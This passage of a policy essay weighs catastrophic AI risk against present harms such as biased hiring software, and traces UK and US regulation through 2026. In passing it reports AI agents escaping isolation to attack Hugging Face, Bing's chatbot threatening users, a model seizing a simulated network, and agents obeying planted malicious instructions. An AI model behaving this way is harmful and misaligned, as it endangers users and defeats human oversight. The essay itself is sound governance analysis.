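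*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) offers a narrower test. It accepts that precaution often fails a cost-benefit analysis because it gives up the gains from new technology. But the analysis may favour acting early when a harm could spread quickly and exponentially through connected systems, as an infection does, so regulators should consider whether it could. A virus easily meets this test, and so does an AI agent that copies itself. Biased hiring software mostly doesn't, because its harm grows with the number of applicants. It comes closer when hundreds of employers buy the same product and one fault leads them all to reject the same people.

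### What is waiting worth?

Suppose a licensing system for AI models would cost $1 billion a year to run and prevent 20% of a $100 billion loss. Nobody knows whether the yearly chance of that loss is 1% or 9%, and the two seem equally likely. The system would have a net cost of $800 million a year at 1% and a net benefit of $800 million at 9%, so on average it breaks even. A year of research would reveal which figure is right.

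If the legislature could repeal the system at no cost, it would lose nothing on average by starting at once. But suppose setting it up also costs $2 billion that no one can recover. Waiting a year gives the legislature an even chance of never having to pay this, which saves $1 billion on average compared with acting now. Waiting is therefore worth most when a rule is hard to undo, as Kapoor and Narayanan fear licensing would be.

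The calculation assumes that research goes ahead during the year of waiting. If companies hold the evidence and only a rule would make them release it, the legislature will know no more in a year than it does today. The calculation also assumes that any loss would be only financial. If the harm is permanent, acting a year later can't undo the harm done in the meantime.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

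New York's hiring law is a good example of acting early and getting stuck, which people usually discuss as a problem with regulating catastrophic risks. The council chose a remedy before anyone had tested it, and five years later the city was still enforcing it badly. The Hugging Face incident is closer to the opposite error, acting too late. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was largely free to decide how to isolate its agents, and the isolation failed.

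The report's first full edition, in January 2025, covered both kinds of risk. The California report summarises its findings as established evidence of harm from scams, sexual images, bias and privacy violations, and growing but unclear evidence of harm from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The 2026 edition left out bias and privacy. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, explained that careful analysis is most valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is highest, and that a United Nations panel would cover wider concerns. This division of labour is sensible, but the most thorough review of AI risk no longer puts the two kinds side by side.

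### Who produces the evidence?

Waiting for evidence before regulating is fair only if that evidence gives an accurate picture of the risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper and his co-authors, argues that it doesn't, for reasons that affect rules on both documented harms and catastrophic risks.

The available evidence is biased in two ways that make catastrophic risks look smaller than they are. First, companies choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed it without ever publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Second, unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and that record had helped engineers discount the warnings.

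Tests of AI models can miss discrimination. Researchers can easily catch a language model insulting an ethnic group and train it to stop, but the same model may go on associating that group with worse jobs, which is harder to detect. Most AI researchers come from a few countries and test for the prejudices they know. Western studies concentrate on race and gender, so a model that discriminated by caste in India could pass their tests.

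Casper and his co-authors suspect that some calls for more evidence serve industry. They report that five of the seventeen academics who asked for a high standard of evidence in a 2024 article had company ties that it didn't disclose, and that one of the five was a vice president at Meta. The article was later updated with a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers were entitled to know about these ties, but the ties don't make the recommendations wrong. The comparison with tobacco companies, which denied dangers that their own research had confirmed, is also imperfect because, as Hiscott acknowledges, some leaders of AI companies advertise the risks of their products. She adds that they may do so to look indispensable to regulators.

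Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for industry influence in 2,664 comments that people and organisations had sent to US agencies about 40 possible AI rules and other requests for information. They used language models to extract the sources cited. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least through public comments. The study can't detect private lobbying or money given to researchers.

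The study also shows how easily a method can exclude ordinary people. Tran and colleagues left out attachments shorter than two pages and very short submissions, which removed 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals. They had good reason, since such comments rarely cite anything. But someone rejected by a hiring program is more likely to write a paragraph about it than a paper with footnotes.

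Casper and his co-authors conclude that governments should stop treating ignorance as an argument against every kind of rule. They accept that it can justify postponing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules promptly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. If a government requires developers to register models above a badly chosen compute threshold, some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. Without a register, though, the government may not know which models exist. Their fifteen proposals include independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

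In the formula, r is close to zero for a register, because a register prevents almost no harm by itself. But it helps officials make better decisions later, so a process rule can be worth having while p is still uncertain. The same argument applies to documented harms. If employers had to give a regulator their hiring data, the regulator would learn how often hiring software discriminates, a figure that New York and Colorado lacked.

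But process rules such as New York's audit law don't automatically produce good evidence. Part of the reason is that lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a plaintiff may later use the document in court. Casper and his co-authors foresaw this problem, and would require companies to produce the documents and let regulators and courts examine them. New York required the documents but let employers decide whether the law applied to them. SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk, but mostly leaves them to assess that risk themselves.

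## Does concern about catastrophic risk draw attention away from present harms?

Many critics of catastrophic-risk rules also object to discussing catastrophic risk at all. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* sets out to answer that editorial. The objection depends on the claim that discussing catastrophic risk takes concern, money or legislation that would otherwise have gone to documented harms.

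*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, divides into three steps the claim that talk of extinction distracts people by feeding hype and investment. Someone making this claim has to show that hype and investment grew, that the talk caused the growth, and that the growth drew attention away from present harms. The second step is especially hard to show, because a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and the investment then made more people worry about extinction.

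The total attention paid to AI can change, so concern about catastrophic risk doesn't necessarily reduce attention to present harms. A legislator who spends an hour on bioweapons might otherwise have spent it on biased software, or on something unrelated to AI, such as farm subsidies. A scare about AI could also lead her to look into bias for the first time. The effect may differ for the public, the press, funders, government bodies and legislatures.

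Much of the disagreement over distraction is about the size of the risks, so proof of distraction wouldn't show that anyone had the wrong priorities. A 5% risk of extinction would deserve some time even if bias then got less attention, whereas time spent on a negligible risk would be wasted even if bias got as much attention as before.

### Public opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. Another read about immediate problems such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, had ChatGPT rewrite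 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, the existential headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows how much these headlines changed each rating and marks the changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

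| Rating | February 2024, 3,000 Americans | May 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | June 2024, 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (significant) | – | +0.25 (significant) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 (significant) | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

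Only the −0.42 result suggests distraction. Alone, it would be unlikely to arise by chance, but Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few results will look striking by luck. After correction for the number of tests, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce it, although that experiment had no British participants.

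People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They also thought existential risks, if they happened, would have about as much impact as immediate ones, which would be odd if they were picturing the end of humanity.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. They can't detect a slow effect, because each person took part only once, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a minister with room for one bill has to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, a more cautious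 claim than the paper's title. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats the result as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A better test would follow the same people for several years and make them divide a fixed budget between the risks.

### Searches, news and money

After the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared in the spring of 2023, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, all critics of the extinction argument, gained Twitter followers faster than before. Allowing for general interest in AI, searches about existential risk had no clear effect on searches for most present harms or for the people who campaign against them. Copyright was a possible exception, with a modest fall. This is weak evidence,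 because ChatGPT was raising interest in almost everything to do with AI, and nobody can observe how many people would have looked up algorithmic bias without the letter and the statement.

The risk of extinction may also have drawn too little public attention to distract people from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the two letters and the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

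The effect on news coverage is harder to judge. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to show that alarmist stories about AI often involve existential themes, but this doesn't establish which stories editors would otherwise have run. A proper test would count each newspaper's articles on bias, fraud and privacy each month from 2021, and check whether the newspapers that gave extinction the most space cut back on those subjects more than others did.

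Some charitable funding for work on present harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's campaign group, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's research institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

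These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible. But foundations can take more than a year to change direction, so the 2023 figures would not show a slower shift. The figures also leave out new donors who might have supported work on bias if they had never heard of extinction risk. Settling the question would require several years of data on each funder's spending by subject, to show whether the same donors moved money from one cause to the other or new donors arrived.

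### Britain drops bias from the remit

The British government provides the strongest evidence of distraction. In 2018 it set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which some hoped would become an independent body with legal power to scrutinise the public sector's algorithms. The Record reported that in September 2023 the government disbanded the centre's advisory board without a public announcement, while the prime minister's office was promoting a new Frontier AI Taskforce. CDEI staff said at a board meeting that for the taskforce and the coming summit, "safety" meant "long-term frontier risks". Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation.

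The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, listed privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test, along with weapons and loss of control.

Researchers at the AI Safety Institute (2024) invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers. When they described a teenager interested in French and history as having affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When they described the same teenager's parents as less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time. Concern about catastrophic risk had helped create this public body, so in this case it helped draw attention to a present harm, class bias.

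On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", which is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of bias in its 2023 list.

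In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle said his department was handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge provided just over £465,000 in grants, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). The government had announced £100 million, more than 200 times as much, for the taskforce that became the institute, as UKAuthority reported. However, this compares one grant scheme with a whole organisation, and Britain's equality and data protection regulators also work on bias. A few weeks before the renaming, DSIT (2025) had split up the unit that grew out of the CDEI and moved its teams elsewhere, saying this would put specialists closer to the work.

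### Who wanted the change?

The timing of the renaming suggests that American politics mattered more than campaigners against catastrophic risk. That week, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) and Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) both describe the renaming as part of an effort to align with Washington. These are interpretations, and Kyle's stated reasons were national security, crime and economic growth.

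People worried about catastrophe also had reasons to dislike the change. Meyer thought the institute no longer seemed focused on AI escaping human control, though Kyle wrote in a letter ten days later that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, was wary. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, quotes its president, Brad Carson: "We can't be secure when AI is unsafe."

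Defenders of work on present harms mostly blamed ministers when a government agency dropped its focus on bias in AI. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned that the government might leave a range of harms unaddressed. Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to superficial scrutiny of military AI and wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. Neither blamed the change on people worried about extinction.

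The subjects that stayed in the AI Security Institute's remit are the strongest evidence about why ministers excluded bias and free speech. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, whose subjects include two documented harms, fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It has also continued to publish research on how AI persuades people. If worry about catastrophe had pushed out present harms in general, fraud should have been excluded along with bias. Bias and free speech were both subjects on which the new American administration had strong views. That administration was already moving away from safety as a goal, and some members of Congress also wanted to rename the American institute.

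This evidence is still consistent with a weaker version of the distraction claim: because British AI policy had centred on frontier models since 2023, bias was a minor part of the institute's work and easy to cut when the politics changed. Data on staffing and budgets by subject from 2022 onwards would help to test this. If work on bias shrank as the taskforce grew, the critics have a good case, but if it shrank only in 2025, the change in political priorities explains more.

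### Legislative time

Richards and his colleagues argued that institutions have limited resources and attention. In a legislature, this could mean that a law on one risk takes up time that could have gone to a law on another. In October 2025 a witness told a UK parliamentary committee that ministers had described their promised AI bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", and that the consultation on it had been delayed. Such a bill might have displaced one on biased software, but nearly a year later Britain still had no AI act of either kind.

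On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* credited the government with important steps on national security but called the legal protection against other AI harms "patchy and confused". It asked for an AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. The government had two months to reply, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

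On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on cyber defence, emergencies involving AI agents and near-miss reporting. Ministers also said they would consider using a cyber security bill already under way to cover loss of control.

Ministers plainly gave security more of their time that autumn. It is less clear whether they took that time from work on discrimination, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and given any government a new reason to act on security. Colorado and the EU also cut back rules on documented harms as rules on catastrophic risk came into force, but the timing doesn't show that one change caused the other. Researchers could run a fairer test by comparing American states that passed a frontier-model law with similar states that didn't, to see whether the first group went on to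 pass fewer bills on discrimination, privacy and fraud.

### Do present harms crowd out catastrophic risk?

Present harms may also draw attention away from catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives.

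But a message can be weak even when nothing else is drawing attention away from it. The paper also cites polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Many people therefore worry about this without acting on it. In surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, concerns about AI of any kind ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Both kinds of AI risk may therefore lose more attention to other subjects than to each other.

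Trippenbach and colleagues, campaigners who take extinction seriously, want to use worries about jobs and children to build demand for laws that would also reduce catastrophic risk. The danger is that legislators could respond to parents by passing a law on children's chatbots and decide they have done enough, in which case concern about present harms would have drawn attention away from catastrophic ones.

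An experiment could test for this by showing some people a story about a chatbot and a child's suicide, then asking everyone to choose between a child-protection bill and a bill on testing frontier models. In an existing study by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read only about immediate harms, and other researchers could use the published dataset to check whether that group became less concerned about existential risks.

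## How did US federal policy move between civil rights and frontier risk?

Britain most likely dropped bias from its AI institute's remit in February 2025 because of American politics. Donald Trump had returned to the White House the month before and had already cancelled Joe Biden's main order on AI. Biden's administration had started with policies against AI discrimination and later added controls on the most powerful models. Trump removed both, then rebuilt the controls in a weaker form as national security policy.

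Both presidents worked mainly through executive orders, memos and voluntary agreements, which a successor can quickly undo. Congress passed the Take It Down Act on nonconsensual sexual images, but by early December 2026 it had passed no general law on algorithmic discrimination or frontier models.

### From discrimination to computing power

On 4 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). It set out five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination as unjustified "different treatment or impacts", so a system could discriminate without anyone intending it to. The blueprint advised developers to assess a system for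 equity while designing it and to guard against data that stand in for race or sex, as quoted in the privacy group EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022). The blueprint was not binding, though the White House suggested that policymakers could "codify these measures into law".

OSTP called the problems "well documented" and pointed to biased or unsafe systems in patient care, hiring and credit. One example was Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which OSTP said had rejected women. OSTP had good evidence that such systems could discriminate, but it presented Amazon's failed trial as harm to real applicants.

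In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It asks organisations to assign responsibility for a system, work out whom it could affect, measure the risks and deal with them. NIST treated harmful bias as one of several things that make a system untrustworthy. It also advised organisations to halt development or deployment both when severe harms are occurring and when catastrophic risks are present. NIST acknowledged that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure many of these risks.

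Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House that July. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and to study bias and privacy. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, from theft. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any already available, including GPT-4, so they left out most of the hiring and lending software that had worried OSTP nine months earlier.

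Biden combined the two agendas in *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023. Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. For frontier models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, security and safety test results. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of the general threshold. The order does not explain the choice of 10^26.

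The civil rights provisions mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies. For example, the Labor Department had to write guidance for government contractors on hiring software, and housing officials had to explain how fair-housing law applied to tenant screening. The order placed no new legal duty on employers with biased hiring tools, but it required companies that trained large enough models to report to the government. Even under Biden, the order's main binding duties on private companies concerned frontier risk.

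Biden's strongest rule against algorithmic discrimination applied to the government itself. In March 2024 a memo from the White House budget office told agencies to identify "safety-impacting" uses of AI, such as controlling a dam or a vehicle, and "rights-impacting" uses, such as screening tenants or job applicants. Agencies had until 1 December to assess, test and start monitoring these systems, or stop using them, unless they obtained a waiver or an extension. For rights-impacting uses, they also had to check for unequal results between groups, correct them, and give people a way to challenge decisions. Vice President Kamala Harris gave the example of a veterans' hospital, which would have to show that its diagnostic software didn't produce racially biased diagnoses before using it. Unlike New York's hiring law, the memo made continued use of a tool depend on its test results. Both categories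 depended on how an agency used a system, not on how powerful the model was, so neither was about catastrophe in the sense used in SB 53.

### What Trump removed and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The 2024 Republican platform had promised this on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. No new research on either kind of risk explains the timing. The revocation ended both the civil rights work and the compulsory reports on frontier models.

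In April the budget office replaced Biden's memo on government AI. The new memo merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and kept the requirements for testing, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals. A use that significantly affects someone's civil rights still counts as high-impact. But it dropped the duty to find and correct unequal results between groups, so a hospital would still have to test its diagnostic software but might never compare the results by race.

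Trump's order on "disparate impact" the same month had more effect outside government. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group much more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, hiring software that favours applicants who live near an office in a mostly white suburb may reject more Black applicants. In a disparate-impact case, the employer would have to show that the practice was necessary for the job. Software has no motives for a court to examine, so a disparate-impact claim is often the most practical way to challenge a biased algorithm.

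Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority. He objected to the rules on constitutional grounds and argued that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. The order contains no figures on how often this happens, or on how often software discriminates. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had settled the first case of algorithmic hiring bias in 2023, then decided to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. Private plaintiffs such as Derek Mobley can still sue, because an executive order can't repeal a statute.

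Frontier testing continued under the Trump administration through a renamed institute. Biden's Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST, and in 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan also recommended research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. It recommended deleting references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk framework.

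The administration did cite evidence of one kind of bias. On the day it published the plan, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. His order described an AI model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when asked for pictures of them. The incident was well documented, but it was no better evidence for a general rule than the Amazon story, since one product's failure doesn't show how common a problem is. Both administrations used vivid but opposite examples of bias to justify policy.

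### The campaign against state laws

Federal officials and lawmakers also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI regulation for ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a ten-year ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and wanted Congress to require developers to disclose how they test powerful models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In September Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed what he called a "light-touch" framework. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reports that his bill would let companies request two-year waivers from certain federal regulations.

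Trump then acted without Congress. His December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened some states' federal broadband money. He complained that differing state laws make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also singled out Colorado, warning that its law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

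Chouldechova's result on COMPAS provides a serious argument for this claim, because it implies that a law demanding equal error rates could make a developer distort accurate scores. But Colorado's law required reasonable care, not equal results, and its definition covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. Trump quoted the definition from just after that word. The law also hadn't taken effect, so nobody could point to a false result it had caused, and the harm was speculative by the standard Newsom had applied to SB 1047.

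An executive order can't override state law by itself, so the administration still needed courts or Congress. The main proposals in Congress differed a great deal in which state laws they would block:

| Proposal | How long | State law on employers' use of hiring software | State safety law on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | 10 years | Blocked | Blocked |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Kept | Blocked |
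| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No end date | Kept | Blocked |

The two 2026 proposals would therefore allow state rules on discrimination by AI users and replace state rules on catastrophic risk with federal ones, which is the reverse of what Trump had wanted in December.

### Early access and export controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which brought back some of what he had revoked. The Congressional Research Service finds that certain tasks in it resemble those in Biden's order. The two treat frontier models quite differently:

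| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a threshold in classified tests of hacking ability |
| Who decides | Anyone can apply the published number | The director of the National Security Agency |
| Developer's part | Must report plans, security and test results | May give the government early access |
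| Dangers in view | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Discrimination | Guidance on hiring, housing, credit and benefits | Not mentioned |

The order's official text provides for up to 30 days of government access before the developer plans to give a model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Many summaries describe this as 30 days before the model's release, but the public may get the model later than those partners do. The order also rules out using this framework to create a compulsory licence for new models.

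Testing what a model can do is a better basis for a rule than counting the operations used to train it, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. But Trump's test covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside it. Because the tests are classified, outsiders also can't judge whether the threshold is better founded than the earlier one of 10^26 operations.

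The order treats some documented harms as crimes. It requires the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or who use AI during a break-in to commit another crime such as fraud. This priority does not cover voice-cloning scams that involve no hacking.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) adds that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. As its title suggests, the article considers this a licensing system in practice, despite the disclaimer in the June order. That disclaimer limits only the order's section on frontier models, so Commerce could still use its powers under other laws.

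The government kept two frontier models off the market for 19 days, a far stronger step than any federal agency had taken against a biased hiring tool. Export law is poorly suited to this because Congress designed it to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. Congress also exempted most decisions under it from the usual rules on public comment and court review, so a company that thinks officials have misjudged its model has few ways to make them show their evidence.

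### Frontier bills in Congress

In the same week as Trump's June order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much broader law. According to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents by the same deadlines as in California's SB 53, and hire a private auditor licensed by CAISI.

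The draft covers some harms to ordinary people. It would raise penalties for fraud that involves AI and require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. But the summary mentions discrimination only when describing a rule that would bar AI companies from punishing whistleblowers for reporting violations.

The draft soon met opposition from both parties. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), Democrats were split between compromising with Republicans and seeking more sweeping regulation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the conservative Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter". The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions and narrowing the preemption, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases. They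 introduced the revised bill in July as the FRONTIER Act.

The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. The Act would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on each new model. Developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would need continuous assessment by a licensed private organisation.

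The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. No federal official could use any other power to restrict a model on these grounds. Commerce could therefore no longer use export controls to deal with an imminent catastrophic risk, but it could still use them for other reasons, such as keeping technology from China.

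The licensed assessors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This cost-benefit test resembles p × r × H > c and has the same weakness, since nobody has a reliable figure for p. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would let the company that profits from a dangerous model make the first decision to release it. The group also dislikes the permanent limit on state laws.

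Senators disagreed about who should do the testing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants federal agencies and the national laboratories to lead it, according to the committee's release *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. The laboratories employ specialists in nuclear weapons and biological defence who can work with secrets that a private auditor may never see. A private auditor also depends on fees from the companies it inspects. New York's hiring audits had this problem, and some employers withheld bad results. The FRONTIER Act would make withholding results harder by sending audit reports to the government and a redacted version to the public. Cantwell had earlier proposed a milder bill with the Republican Todd Young. That bill, from February 2026, would establish CAISI in law and have it write voluntary standards with industry.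 Young's office (2026) said it reflected priorities in Trump's AI Action Plan.

By September Cruz, who a year earlier had wanted to waive federal rules for AI companies, was negotiating a tougher bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the bill would legally require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the company challenge the decision in court. But the senators published no text, and by the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

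Civil rights bills on AI had been stalling in Congress for longer. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill that would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and made large companies assess their algorithms, but the full House never voted on it. Congress also hasn't passed Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, first introduced in 2024, which would require independent audits of algorithms used in decisions such as hiring and lending.

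### Evidence, industry, China and voters

New evidence was probably the main reason hacking rose on the federal agenda. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in British government tests, and Trump's order on hacking followed in June. The order doesn't mention any test or incident, so the connection is a guess based on the timing.

The effect of the Hugging Face attack is easier to see. Within days of its disclosure, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, Baeza Garcia (2026) describes the bill as a response to the attack. Representative Erin Houchin also cited the attack in support of the FRONTIER Act, saying in a release from Trahan's office, "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The attack can't have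 inspired that act, though, because the sponsors had released their first draft in June. It also wasn't enough to get the Senate to agree.

The leading AI companies disagreed on policy and didn't always get their way. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. Trump later adopted a similar policy, though OpenAI's request may not have been the cause, since his allies already disliked regulation. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and later had to withdraw its own models on government orders.

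Officials used rivalry with China to argue both for fewer rules and for more testing. The AI Action Plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", treated regulation as something that could slow America down. But competition also gave CAISI a reason to exist. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. There was no comparable argument for work on hiring bias, because a fairer hiring tool gives a country no obvious advantage over China.

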